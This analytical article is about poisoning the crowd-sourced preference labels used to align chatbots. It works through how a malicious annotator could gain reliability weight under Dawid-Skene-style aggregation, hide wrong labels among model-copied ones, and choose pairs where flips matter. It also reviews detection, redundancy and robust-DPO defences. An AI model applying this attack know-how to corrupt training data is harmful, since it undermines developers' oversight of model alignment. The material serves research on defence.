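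A requester could instead look for a sudden drop in one worker's score. If the attacker corrupted none of the first 100 labels and ten of the next 100, the expected drop between the two halves would be 8.5 points. But the score for each half has a larger standard error than the score for the whole job, so the drop is again only about 1.7 standard errors. The attacker can avoid even that drop by spreading the wrong labels over the whole job.

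### Scores that depend on the worker's own votes

The method estimates a worker's accuracy by comparing their votes with its own consensus, which those votes help to form. The calculation so far has simplified this by treating the accepted labels as fixed. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the Dawid-Skene approach as "a popularity contest for labels". *Towards Group Learning* (2022) explicitly uses agreement in place of accuracy in a model of voting, where judges estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert and then apply the log-odds formula.

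On a small panel, this inflates everyone's score. If two honest workers are each right 75% of the time and a third worker flips a coin on every item, the honest workers agree with each other on 62.5% of items, and the coin-flipper matches them on half of those. On the remaining 37.5%, the honest workers split, so the coin-flipper casts the deciding vote and is always in the majority. Overall, the coin-flipper matches the majority on about 69% of items, and each honest worker matches it on 81%. A 25-point gap in accuracy becomes a 12-point gap in agreement with the majority. The Dawid-Skene method can correct some of this in later rounds, but it usually starts from a majority vote.

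Because of this circularity, a wrong label that wins the vote counts as agreement for the attacker. Li and Yu propose a method that starts from the majority vote, scores each worker by the share of labels that match its current output, reweights the votes and repeats. If all the attacker's wrong labels win, such a method would raise the attacker's apparent accuracy from 80.75% to 85.75%, slightly above the 85% the attacker would have scored by never cheating, and would raise the attacker's weight to 1.79. Under Dawid-Skene, a wrong label that wins at 55% counts as only a little over half a match, so the apparent accuracy would rise to about 83.5% in the next round. Honest workers who gave the right answers lose credit on the same items. Miao and colleagues build this feedback into their attack.

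Requesters still have good reasons to use weights. In *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020), crowd workers marked which sentences in online forum posts gave advice. The researchers combined the labels with Dawid-Skene and measured each worker's accuracy against the result. Experts separately labeled a sample, and the Dawid-Skene labels agreed with theirs more than majority-vote labels did. When workers merely vary in quality, the consensus can be a good substitute for the truth. But overall agreement with experts is a poor test of whether the labels are right on a handful of items an attacker chooses, because a few wrong labels would hardly change it.

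### How much a different weighting rule would help

The log-odds weight has no upper limit. A worker at 99% has a weight of 4.60, more than four workers at 75% combined. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), a mathematical study of when majorities reach the right answer, warns that these weights can cause problems in practice even though they are optimal in theory, and compares them with bounded weights. In the running example, a cap of 1.2 would stop the attacker from outvoting two honest workers at 65%, but it would also reduce the influence of workers who really are excellent.

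Li and Yu's method uses a flatter weight, proportional to 2*a* − 1, which is close to the log-odds weight near 50% but cannot exceed 1. They report that the method was at least as accurate as the leading alternatives and about a hundred times faster. The flatter weight barely changes the running example. The attacker's vote has a weight of 0.615 and the votes of the two workers at 65% have a weight of 0.30 each, so the attacker still wins, and the break-even point falls only from 67% to 65%.

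A rule that compares each worker with the whole pool can make much more difference. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* applies one such rule to numerical answers. Each worker's weight is the logarithm of all workers' total disagreement divided by that worker's own disagreement. For yes-or-no labels in a pool of 50 workers, 49 of them honest and 65% accurate, the rule would give the attacker a weight of 4.50 and each honest worker 3.90, so the attacker's vote would count only slightly more than anyone else's. The same study proposes splitting the workers on each item into groups, averaging within each group and taking the median of the averages, so that one heavy vote can distort only its own group's average. This requires more workers per item than the three who label each pair of products.

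A new worker can get too much weight from a short record. If the worker submits labels from a model that matches 85% of accepted labels, the first ten will all match about one time in five. The worker's estimated accuracy is then 100%, and the log-odds weight is infinite. Berend and Kontorovich avoid this by smoothing the estimate, which means adding imaginary results to the record. With one extra match and one extra miss, ten matches out of ten give a weight of ln(11) = 2.40. In their simulations with five voters of randomly chosen accuracy, the unsmoothed log-odds weight needed about 60 labels per voter to beat a simple linear weight, while the smoothed version beat both throughout. Smoothing limits the weight of a new account but barely lowers that of an established one. An attacker with 162 matches out of 200 has a weight of 1.45 without the imaginary results and 1.43 with them.

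### What agreement buys when every vote counts once

Many projects don't weight votes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed papers that introduced text datasets at leading language-processing conferences. Among the papers where combining labels was relevant, 34% reported majority voting and 14% had a skilled person settle the labels. Only two papers, or 1%, reported a probabilistic method such as Dawid-Skene, and 46% did not make their method clear. The survey covers published research up to 2022, so the share of weighted methods could be quite different for the private preference data that companies collect.

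*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* notes that a free toolkit includes Dawid-Skene and several related methods, so software is no longer much of an obstacle. Some researchers still prefer to count votes equally. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines labels from eleven language models, uses majority voting because it is simple and needs no tuning. It also cites earlier findings that majority voting beats the complex methods when 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators label the items.

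Even without weights, a requester can use agreement to decide which workers to keep. *DAiSEE* (2016), which collected crowd labels of people's engagement in video clips, compared its workers with a standard set by experts and removed everyone whose agreement coefficient was below 0.5 before combining the labels. On a yes-or-no task with evenly balanced answers, a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to matching 75% of the labels. If a requester applied that cutoff to agreement with the accepted labels, an attacker with an expected agreement rate of 80.75% would fail it less than 1% of the time over 200 labels, while an honest worker with a true rate of exactly 75% would fail it nearly half the time.

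Staying in the pool gives the attacker one ordinary vote on each target item, which has some influence on a small panel. If the other two workers are honest and 75% accurate, a deliberately wrong vote wins whenever at least one of them makes a mistake, which happens 44% of the time. With a third honest worker in the attacker's place, the majority would be wrong only 16% of the time. At 65% accuracy, these figures are 58% and 28%. Under the log-odds weights, the attacker would have won every time at 65%, so the heavier vote adds 42 percentage points to the success rate of an ordinary vote.

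A good score also protects the labels that the attacker has already submitted. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends that requesters who remove an annotator have that person's items labeled again, which would erase the earlier corruption. This protection matters only where requesters remove annotators, and only 13% of the papers with human annotation reported doing so.

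The survey also describes how requesters may reward good scores with more demanding work, such as checking other annotators' labels or settling disagreements. This could matter more than a heavier vote, because an attacker in that role could decide an item alone, whatever the weighting rule. But the attacker would also see a larger share of disputed items, on which a model's guesses are least reliable.

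## Spending the trust on chosen items: what the attacker must know and what it achieves

A trusted worker who gives a wrong label can still lose the vote, which lowers the worker's score without changing the result. Knowing beforehand which votes are close therefore helps a great deal. In the best-known attack studies, the malicious workers know this because the researchers let them see the honest workers' labels. An annotator with a chatbot has only a prediction of what most people will answer. Whether that annotator can spend trust on chosen items, as the fourth premise claims, depends on how well the published attacks would work without seeing the honest workers' labels.

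### What a guess at the majority leaves out

An attacker who can see the honest labels knows the likely accepted answer to each item and how evenly people are split over it. Under a weighted method, the attacker can also work out how much weight each answer has, since the labels show who voted for what. An attacker who has only a model's guess knows just the likely answer, and the guess is sometimes wrong.

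Seeing the other workers' votes would help an attacker a lot on a small panel. Suppose two honest workers, each right 75% of the time, and one attacker label every item with equal votes. The honest workers split on 37.5% of items. An attacker who sees their votes can give the wrong answer only on those items, make it the majority label every time, and agree with the majority everywhere else. An attacker who can't see the votes and picks targets at random succeeds only 44% of the time. Even that figure slightly overstates the attacker's effect, because it includes the 6% of items on which both honest workers are wrong and the label would have been wrong anyway.

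An attacker who knew which items are hard could recover part of the loss. On items that honest workers label correctly only 60% of the time, a blind vote would win 64% of attempts. Models are poor at estimating how divided people are, although disagreement among several models is a more promising sign. Even a good estimate would not show whether the two people who labeled a particular item agreed.

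We infer that the published attacks would also work for an attacker who has only a model's guesses. This inference is safer for the camouflage than for the choice of targets.

### Attackers who can see the votes

Miao and colleagues gave their attacker the most help. The malicious workers knew the aggregation method and, in the main experiments, every honest label, but the researchers assigned their items at random. In the smile dataset, which had about eight labels per item, two malicious workers with 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the 2,134 final labels. That is at least 214 changes from labeling at most 500 different items. Some of the changes may have been to items that neither of them labeled, because their votes also altered the weights of honest workers.

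The same attack changed under 2% of the final labels on the tweets, which have twenty labels each. This was true even when three malicious workers each labeled 700 of the 1,000 tweets, and when malicious workers made up 27% of the crowd.

These figures count changed labels, not errors. Tahmasebian and colleagues object that an attack can also turn a wrong label into a right one, which helps the requester, so the 10% is an upper limit on new errors.

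Miao and colleagues also limited the attacker's view to between 30% and 70% of the items. The malicious workers then labeled only items whose honest labels they could see. They changed fewer labels as their view shrank, but on the smile dataset they kept their high reliability ratings even at 30%. This suggests that attackers need less information to appear reliable than to change labels. It doesn't show that guessing the honest labels would be enough, since these workers never had to label an item without seeing them.

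Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023), changed two of the assumptions. Their malicious workers could choose which items to label, and did not know the aggregation method. The attacker planned against a known method, such as Dawid-Skene, and relied on the attack working against the unknown method too, which it often did. When the attacker could see all the honest labels and had five accounts each labeling half of the product pairs, an attack planned against Dawid-Skene overturned 93% of the correct labels under that method and 47% under majority voting. But those five accounts supplied about five-sixths as many labels as all 176 honest workers together, so the attack used far more than a few well-chosen labels.

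In a more realistic test, the attackers could see the honest labels on only 30% of the items. Three of the datasets had five malicious accounts each, and the product dataset had one. Each account labeled 30% of the items. The success rate is the share of correct final labels that became incorrect. The table also gives results from a separate test, in which Chen and colleagues scored two malicious workers and the honest workers on ten gold questions.

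| Task | Honest labels per item | Success with 30% visible | Attackers' gold score | Honest workers' gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 10 | 1.84% | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 1.39% | 74.1% | 83.5% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 20 | 0.16% | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Matching products | 3 | 0.30% | 90.5% | 78.6% |

The attackers overturned at most about nine labels in the first dataset, eleven in the second, two in the third and 25 in the fourth. They submitted at least 80 labels for every one they overturned, and more than 900 on the tweets. They were trying to overturn as many labels as possible, on any items, and could see the votes on every item they labeled. A chatbot user who wants to overturn the labels on particular items and can't see any votes should expect to do worse with the same number of submitted labels.

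Chen and colleagues report that their malicious workers did better on average on the gold questions than honest ones, but the difference is small. The means over the four datasets are 81.7% and 81.4%, and the attackers scored lower in two of the four. Their best result was on the product dataset, where 88% of the labels are negative according to Tahmasebian and colleagues, so a worker who called every pair different could expect to score nearly as well as the attackers did. However, the attackers' largest shortfall, about nine points, is less than one question in a test of ten, so a requester could not reject them individually on that evidence without rejecting many honest workers.

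*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* describes attackers who target particular items. In one experiment, 38 honest workers rated the emotion in texts from -100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. Four malicious workers, who could see all the honest ratings, targeted 60 of the texts, with one malicious rating on each. Under a method that weights workers by their agreement with the consensus, they produced an average squared error of 93.69, equivalent to a shift of about 10 points on the 200-point scale. In a version with less information, the attacker needed to see honest ratings only on the target texts, and did more damage when more of those ratings were visible. To protect their weight on the other targets, the malicious workers also gave up on some that they had little chance of moving, which an attacker can't identify without seeing the ratings.

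### An attacker who sees only the assigned items

One published experiment comes much closer to the chatbot scheme. Tahmasebian and colleagues simulated malicious workers who saw only the items assigned to them. They answered most items truthfully and gave the wrong answer on a set of targets, which made up 20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets.

As the researchers added more malicious workers, accuracy on the targets fell, while accuracy over the whole dataset rose because the attackers answered the other items truthfully. A requester who had experts check a random sample could therefore conclude that the new workers were helping. Dawid-Skene was among the worst methods at protecting the targets, and the best was a neural network that combines the answers without computing an explicit score for each worker.

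When the attackers spread their wrong answers over a larger share of the items, Dawid-Skene identified them more easily and they became less effective. Spreading out reduced their effectiveness less on the product pairs, which have only three labels each.

The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need other people's votes, but it assumes two other advantages. The simulated workers knew the right answer to every item, whereas a chatbot user would have only a model's guess on most of them. The researchers also added malicious workers in groups, the smallest of which made up 10% of all workers, or about 20 accounts beside the 176 honest workers in the product dataset. A single annotator would have had far less effect.

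Tahmasebian and colleagues report that at low shares of malicious workers, these attackers reduced accuracy on the targets more than attackers with full knowledge did. This comparison can't establish how much attackers gain from seeing the votes, because the two groups had different numbers of targets. The fully informed attackers targeted 1% of the product pairs or 0.5% of the tweets.

### Reaching the targets and outvoting the rest

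An attacker can corrupt an item only if the platform lets them label it. In the product dataset, the average worker labeled 141 of 8,315 pairs, so under random assignment such a worker would have a 1.7% chance of receiving any given pair. An attacker targeting ten specific pairs would have about a one-in-six chance of receiving at least one. To have an even chance of receiving one specific pair, the attacker would need about 40 accounts, each labeling 141 pairs.

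Random assignment gives much less protection against an attacker who wants to skew all labels on a subject. If 5% of the pairs concern one company's products, the average worker receives about seven of them. The attacker still controls only a small part of the labels on that subject, but every account receives some targets. Chen and colleagues also point out that real platforms often let workers select their own items. An attacker who can browse or skip tasks can look for targets instead of waiting to be assigned them.

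Redundancy, the number of labels per item, limits the attacker more dependably. The next table gives the chance that the wrong answer wins when the attacker votes for it, assuming that the other workers are honest, independent and 75% accurate, and that all votes count equally. The last column gives the chance that the wrong answer wins if an honest worker takes the attacker's place.

| Labels per item | Wrong answer wins, one attacker | Wrong answer wins, all honest |
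|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 26% | 10% |
| 11 | 8% | 3% |
| 21 | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Extra weight weakens this limit but doesn't remove it. On a panel of 21 whose honest members are 65% accurate, the wrong label wins 12% of the time if the attacker's vote has ordinary weight, and 24% of the time if it has the weight of the attacker who corrupted one label in twenty. The calculation also assumes that honest workers err independently. Additional labels help the requester much less on an item that misleads most people in the same way.

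A developer may buy only one label for a preference pair, as in the top row. The annotator then decides the pair alone, and a reliability weight is irrelevant. Agreement still matters if the developer checks each annotator's work by having a second person label a sample of pairs. The annotator can't know which pairs are in the sample, so the camouflage has to cover every pair, but it only serves to avoid dismissal.

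### Choosing a wrong label that does harm

A preference label offers only two choices, so the attacker's skill lies in choosing which pairs to target. If one answer is plainly better, the honest annotators will choose it and outvote the attacker. The attacker has a fair chance of winning when the two answers are about equally good, but the model then learns very little that is wrong from the accepted label.

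The pairs most useful to the attacker have one answer with a serious fault that hurried readers overlook, such as an invented quotation in a fluent history essay. Finding such pairs takes close reading and some knowledge of the subject. On many of them, the honest annotators will pick the faulty answer anyway, so the attacker adds nothing.

Reversing the model's answer without reading the item is a poor substitute for this work. If the model is wrong on 15% of two-option items, an attacker who always reverses its answer will be right on those items. The proportion will be higher on difficult items, where the votes are closest. So a person still has to read the target items, and that effort grows with the number of labels the attacker wants to corrupt.

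### What a few corrupted pairs do to a trained model

According to *SAFER*, the 2024 attacks that needed to flip only 0.3% of preference labels also got past conventional defenses. These attacks ranked pairs by their likely effect on training to choose which to flip. An annotator who sees only a small part of the dataset can't do this.

Most annotators also couldn't flip 0.3% of the labels. Someone who labels 1% of a dataset with one label per pair, and corrupts 5% of that work, flips 0.05% of the labels. To reach 0.3% at the same rate of corruption, they would have to label 6% of the dataset. If each pair instead received three equal votes and honest workers were 75% accurate, more than half of the attempted flips would also fail.

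Work from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on how many flips an attacker needs in principle. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives an answer for a simplified form of DPO, the technique that trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model would best fit the data. Flipping one label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in. The attacker needs enough flips to cancel the pull of the original labels away from the behavior the attacker wants, so

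number of flips ≥ *G* / (2β)

where *G* is the strength of that pull and β is a training setting that scales the effect of each pair. If *G* is 100 and β is 0.1, no attack with fewer than 500 flips can reach the target behavior exactly.

*G* adds up the pull of all the pairs, so doubling the dataset with the same mix of pairs roughly doubles both *G* and the minimum number of flips. The share of corrupted labels therefore matters more than their number, which puts a lone annotator on a large project at a disadvantage. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when attackers add false pairs instead, the number they need also grows in proportion to the original dataset. An attack may need more flips than the formula's minimum, and for some target behaviors no set of flips will work.

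*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows that an attacker who has planned one set of label flips can often find a smaller set with the same effect, especially when the dataset has far more pairs than the reward model has features to fit. This is possible because, in a large preference dataset, many different sets of flips would produce the same reward model. The analysis assumes that the attacker can adjust the share of annotators who prefer each answer by any amount, but real labels can change that share only in steps.

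Repetition also protects the model against flips that aren't coordinated across the dataset. Suppose 20 pairs pose nearly the same choice and the attacker flips one. The other 19 still favor the better answer, so the reward model should learn to prefer it with a probability of about 95%. If only one pair in the dataset covers a rare subject, flipping it could reverse what the model learns there. A few corrupted pairs are therefore more likely to matter on a narrow subject with little honest data than to change a chatbot's general behavior. This is an inference from how reward models train, and flipping single pairs on subjects with different amounts of coverage could test it.

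Most of these studies leave out the stage at which a requester might catch the attacker. The attacker in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* is nominally an annotator, but can see the whole labeled dataset and flip any label in it. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker is the training platform, which finds the pairs on a chosen subject and reverses some or all of their labels without having to pass an agreement check or win a vote. These results show the damage that wrong labels can do once they are in the training data, but not how many an annotator could get into it.

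A requester who looks only at the data may have trouble finding malicious labels after they are submitted. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports tests of statistical detectors on poisoned preference pairs for training image generators. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean pairs, the detectors caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught. The tests covered only images and one kind of attack, so detection rates for text could be different.

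*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) proposes a defense that does not need to identify the bad labels. It removes the *K* pairs with the greatest influence on training, whether or not they look suspicious, or gradually reduces their influence. The paper proves a limit on how far any *K* flips can distort the training signal, and the limit holds no matter how trusted the annotator was. However, the requester has to choose *K* without knowing how many labels are corrupt, and the trimming also discards honest pairs that the model would have learned a lot from.

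## Ordinary workers who use chatbots, and why they make malice harder to see

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the other annotators are honest people who make their own mistakes. If some of them also paste their items into a chatbot, a requester who notices chatbot use will usually have an innocent explanation for it. The majority answer also moves towards the chatbots' answers, which changes what an agreement score measures. Both effects depend on how many workers do this, and the second also depends on whether different chatbots make the same mistakes.

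### Two estimates from 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and others that ChatGPT had written. The classifier marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as model-written, or 15 (33%) when the researchers required near certainty. They also checked its results against keystroke records. It marked none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as model-written. Because the sample was small, the higher estimate has a wide margin of error, from 31% to 61%.

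*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) used the same task on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. It estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. The study then randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three sets of instructions with three ways of showing the abstract. The instructions didn't mention AI, asked workers to summarize "in your own words", or told them not to use ChatGPT or similar models. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

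With no request and no obstacle, the estimated rate of model use was 27.6%. The explicit instruction cut it to 15.9% when combined with the image and 15.8% with blocked copying. Asking people to use their own words did little to reduce it. Workers' own reports would have been a poor guide, since only 11 of the 31 people identified as model users by the most reliable signs admitted to using one.

Prevention also had drawbacks. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those written under the explicit instruction kept 6.2% fewer of the keywords that carry essential information, the researchers' proxy for quality. The model-written summaries kept more of those keywords than the human ones, but were also much more like one another. A requester who blocks pasting also can no longer use it as evidence of chatbot use.

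These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model, so the rates were probably higher than on ordinary work. Images are also no longer much of an obstacle, because current chatbots can read a screenshot.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most estimates of chatbot use rely on workers' own reports or on error-prone detection tools. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined the chats directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They used a language model to classify whether any chat during a submission had supplied part of an answer. Its classifications agreed well, though not perfectly,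 with those of human annotators on a sample of 100.

About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had used AI on a study at least once. The estimate was 14% when workers reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, which hid their individual answers.

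The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because every worker observed was a regular ChatGPT user. Sehgal and colleagues found chatbot assistance more often on longer and better-paid studies, so workers might use chatbots more on a long annotation job than on a five-minute survey.

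How many workers use chatbots depends heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk, counting anyone who admitted using a model or who repeatedly copied questions out and pasted text in. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organized accounts, since 41% of the participants there came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

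Xu and Malkin also tested deterrents. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but the groups were too small to show that the request had caused the drop. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced estimated AI use to at least 27.5%, but 29% of the answers were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Some participants also seem to have disabled the blocking code.

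Automated agents, which complete whole surveys without a person, are a separate and more disputed matter. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and careless people can also fail such tests. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, has now detected some agents on its platforms after long finding none.

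### Why the rate for labels is largely unknown

Chatbot use is harder to detect in multiple-choice labels than in written answers. A worker who takes a paragraph from a chatbot usually pastes it, and the wording may resemble other workers' answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that flags people who paste text or press far too few keys for the length of their answer. Choosing between two answers in a preference pair, however, takes one click whether the worker read both or asked a model.

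The signs that requesters rely on are therefore mostly useless for labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written answers, most often from the writing style or unusually fast completion. Of these signs, only speed applies to labels, and it isn't dependable. The participants Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes, compared with six), although the difference could have been chance. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that free-text answers separated nine automated agents from people far better than ratings did.

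A worker who uses a chatbot to write text may still answer multiple-choice questions without it. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly. Only 67% of the flagged participants got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Some flagged participants probably pasted in chatbot-written paragraphs but clicked through the choices carelessly themselves, though Xu and Malkin could not confirm this.

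The chat histories provide the best available evidence about choices. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, or about 0.5% of all submissions. This isn't a rate for labeling, because the submissions covered research studies of every kind, and the calculation doesn't show how many of them asked for labels or how many labels in each came from a model. The contractors who supply preference data to AI developers use different workers and rules, so their rate could be much higher or lower.

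A requester normally cannot see a worker's chats. Prolific's optional detector for chatbot-written answers covers only open-ended questions, according to Sehgal and colleagues. In February 2026 Prolific added a check for automated browsers that covers every type of question, but it would probably miss a person who reads a chatbot's answer on a second screen and clicks it by hand.

### How innocent users give a poisoner cover

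Suppose a pool of 1,000 annotators contains one poisoner who uses a chatbot and 100 ordinary workers who use one to save time. A perfect test for chatbot use would flag all 101, and each would have a less than 1% chance of being the poisoner. The requester could remove the poisoner by dismissing everyone flagged, but would lose about a tenth of the workforce. Keeping them all because their labels seem good enough would also keep the poisoner.

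Requesters are often lenient. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers, 39% blocked the workers responsible and 30% took no action; 57% excluded the affected data and 14% kept it without special treatment. Sehgal and colleagues found that requesters paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions visibly prohibited AI and the requester had made a decision. A poisoner caught using a chatbot therefore has an ordinary excuse and may face no penalty.

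Ordinary chatbot use hides malicious workers better on some platforms than on others. On Mechanical Turk, most workers may use chatbots. On Prolific, only 13.5% of the observed workers had used ChatGPT on 2% or more of their submissions, and workers who used it would often ask about a single answer. Someone who took 95% of their labels from a model would be unusual there, but a requester would have to see the chats, or find some other sign in the labels, to know that the worker had done so.

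Even proof that a worker relied heavily on a chatbot wouldn't establish malicious intent, because someone who uses one to save time may also overrule it now and then. The requester would have to find the labels that differ from the chatbot's answers and judge each one on its merits.

### When three of five workers submit the same answer

Suppose three of the five workers on every item submit one model's answer. That answer always wins the majority vote, so those three match the accepted label 100% of the time. If the model is right on 85% of two-option items, the accepted labels are right 85% of the time. Five honest workers who are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes would produce labels that are right about 90% of the time.

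The two remaining honest workers look worse than they are. Each matches the accepted label when both they and the model are right, or when both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675

An honest worker's agreement rate is therefore 67.5%, compared with about 78% on a panel of five honest workers. A requester who dismissed anyone below 75% after 200 labels would almost always dismiss this worker. The log-odds formula would cut the honest worker's weight from 1.10 to 0.73. A time-saver with 200 matches out of 200 would get a weight of 5.30 even after smoothing, about seven times the honest worker's.

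This helps a poisoner earn trust but can make that trust harder to exploit. Suppose the poisoner is one of the three and gives a wrong label on an item that the model gets right. The two time-savers still submit the right answer. If votes count equally, the wrong label wins only when both honest workers also make a mistake, which happens 6% of the time. On a panel with four honest workers, it would win 26% of the time. Under the log-odds weights, the wrong label would never win, because the two time-savers would outvote everyone else.

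Real chatbot users are more likely to be scattered across panels. The next table assumes panels of three workers with equal votes. It also assumes that honest workers are right 75% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In the last column, each of the other workers has a 30% chance of using the same model to save time.

| | No other chatbot users | 30% use the same model |
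|---|---|---|
| Worker who submits the model's answers matches the majority | 86% | 93% |
| Honest worker matches the majority | 81% | 80% |
| Deliberately wrong label wins where the model is right | 44% | 32% |
| Deliberately wrong label wins where the model is wrong | 44% | 72% |

Shared chatbot use therefore raises the poisoner's score and protects most items, but it exposes the ones that the model gets wrong. A poisoner who notices that the chatbot is wrong about an item can submit its answer anyway, and no comparison with the chatbot's output or the time-savers' labels will show anything odd. The poisoner still makes a difference, because an honest worker in the poisoner's place would have reduced the wrong label's chance of winning from 72% to 35%. However, the attacker can only use items that the model gets wrong in a direction the attacker wants.

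*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows how far a model's suggestions can move the consensus. Five annotators tagged each of 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination. When annotators had not seen GPT-4's suggested tags, a majority endorsed 40% of them. When annotators had seen them, a majority endorsed between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page displayed the suggestions. Unanimous endorsement rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

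These annotators read the quotes and were free to disagree, so people who submit a chatbot's answers without reading them should each move the consensus more. But the researchers showed every annotator the same suggestions, and a real crowd would include people who had seen none.

The suggestions also made the model a better predictor of the majority. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the tags of annotators who had worked alone and 0.79 against the tags of annotators who had seen its suggestions. An attacker using a model that other workers also use should therefore guess the majority more accurately than studies with unaided people imply.

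### Whether different chatbots make the same mistakes

Workers choose their own chatbots, so the three-of-five example would be unrealistic if different chatbots were rarely wrong on the same preference pairs. Each pair has only one wrong answer, so two chatbots that are both wrong on a pair always agree.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs with trusted labels. Their accuracy ranged from 91% to 93%. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same pairs. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. If two models each err on 8% of pairs, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

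A standard formula converts this correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 votes. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

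Using chatbots from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download. Crowd workers are more likely to use a popular chatbot than to run a small model at home, so the higher figures probably apply better to them.

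*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured errors against the majority of 100 human annotators instead of a trusted answer, so its results apply more directly to agreement checks. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

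Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation between the models' errors in Kohli's main dataset. The majority vote of the nine models matched the human majority 72% of the time. It would have matched about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently at each level of difficulty. The Dawid-Skene method and weighting by accuracy recovered at most 11% of this shortfall, even when Kohli gave them the correct labels. A requester who unknowingly hires nine chatbot users therefore can't expect a better weighting formula to correct for their shared errors. A score that discounts agreement with a model's answer instead measures what the worker adds to that answer.

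When there are several wrong options, models also tend to choose the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of this overlap probably comes from wrong answers that people find tempting too.

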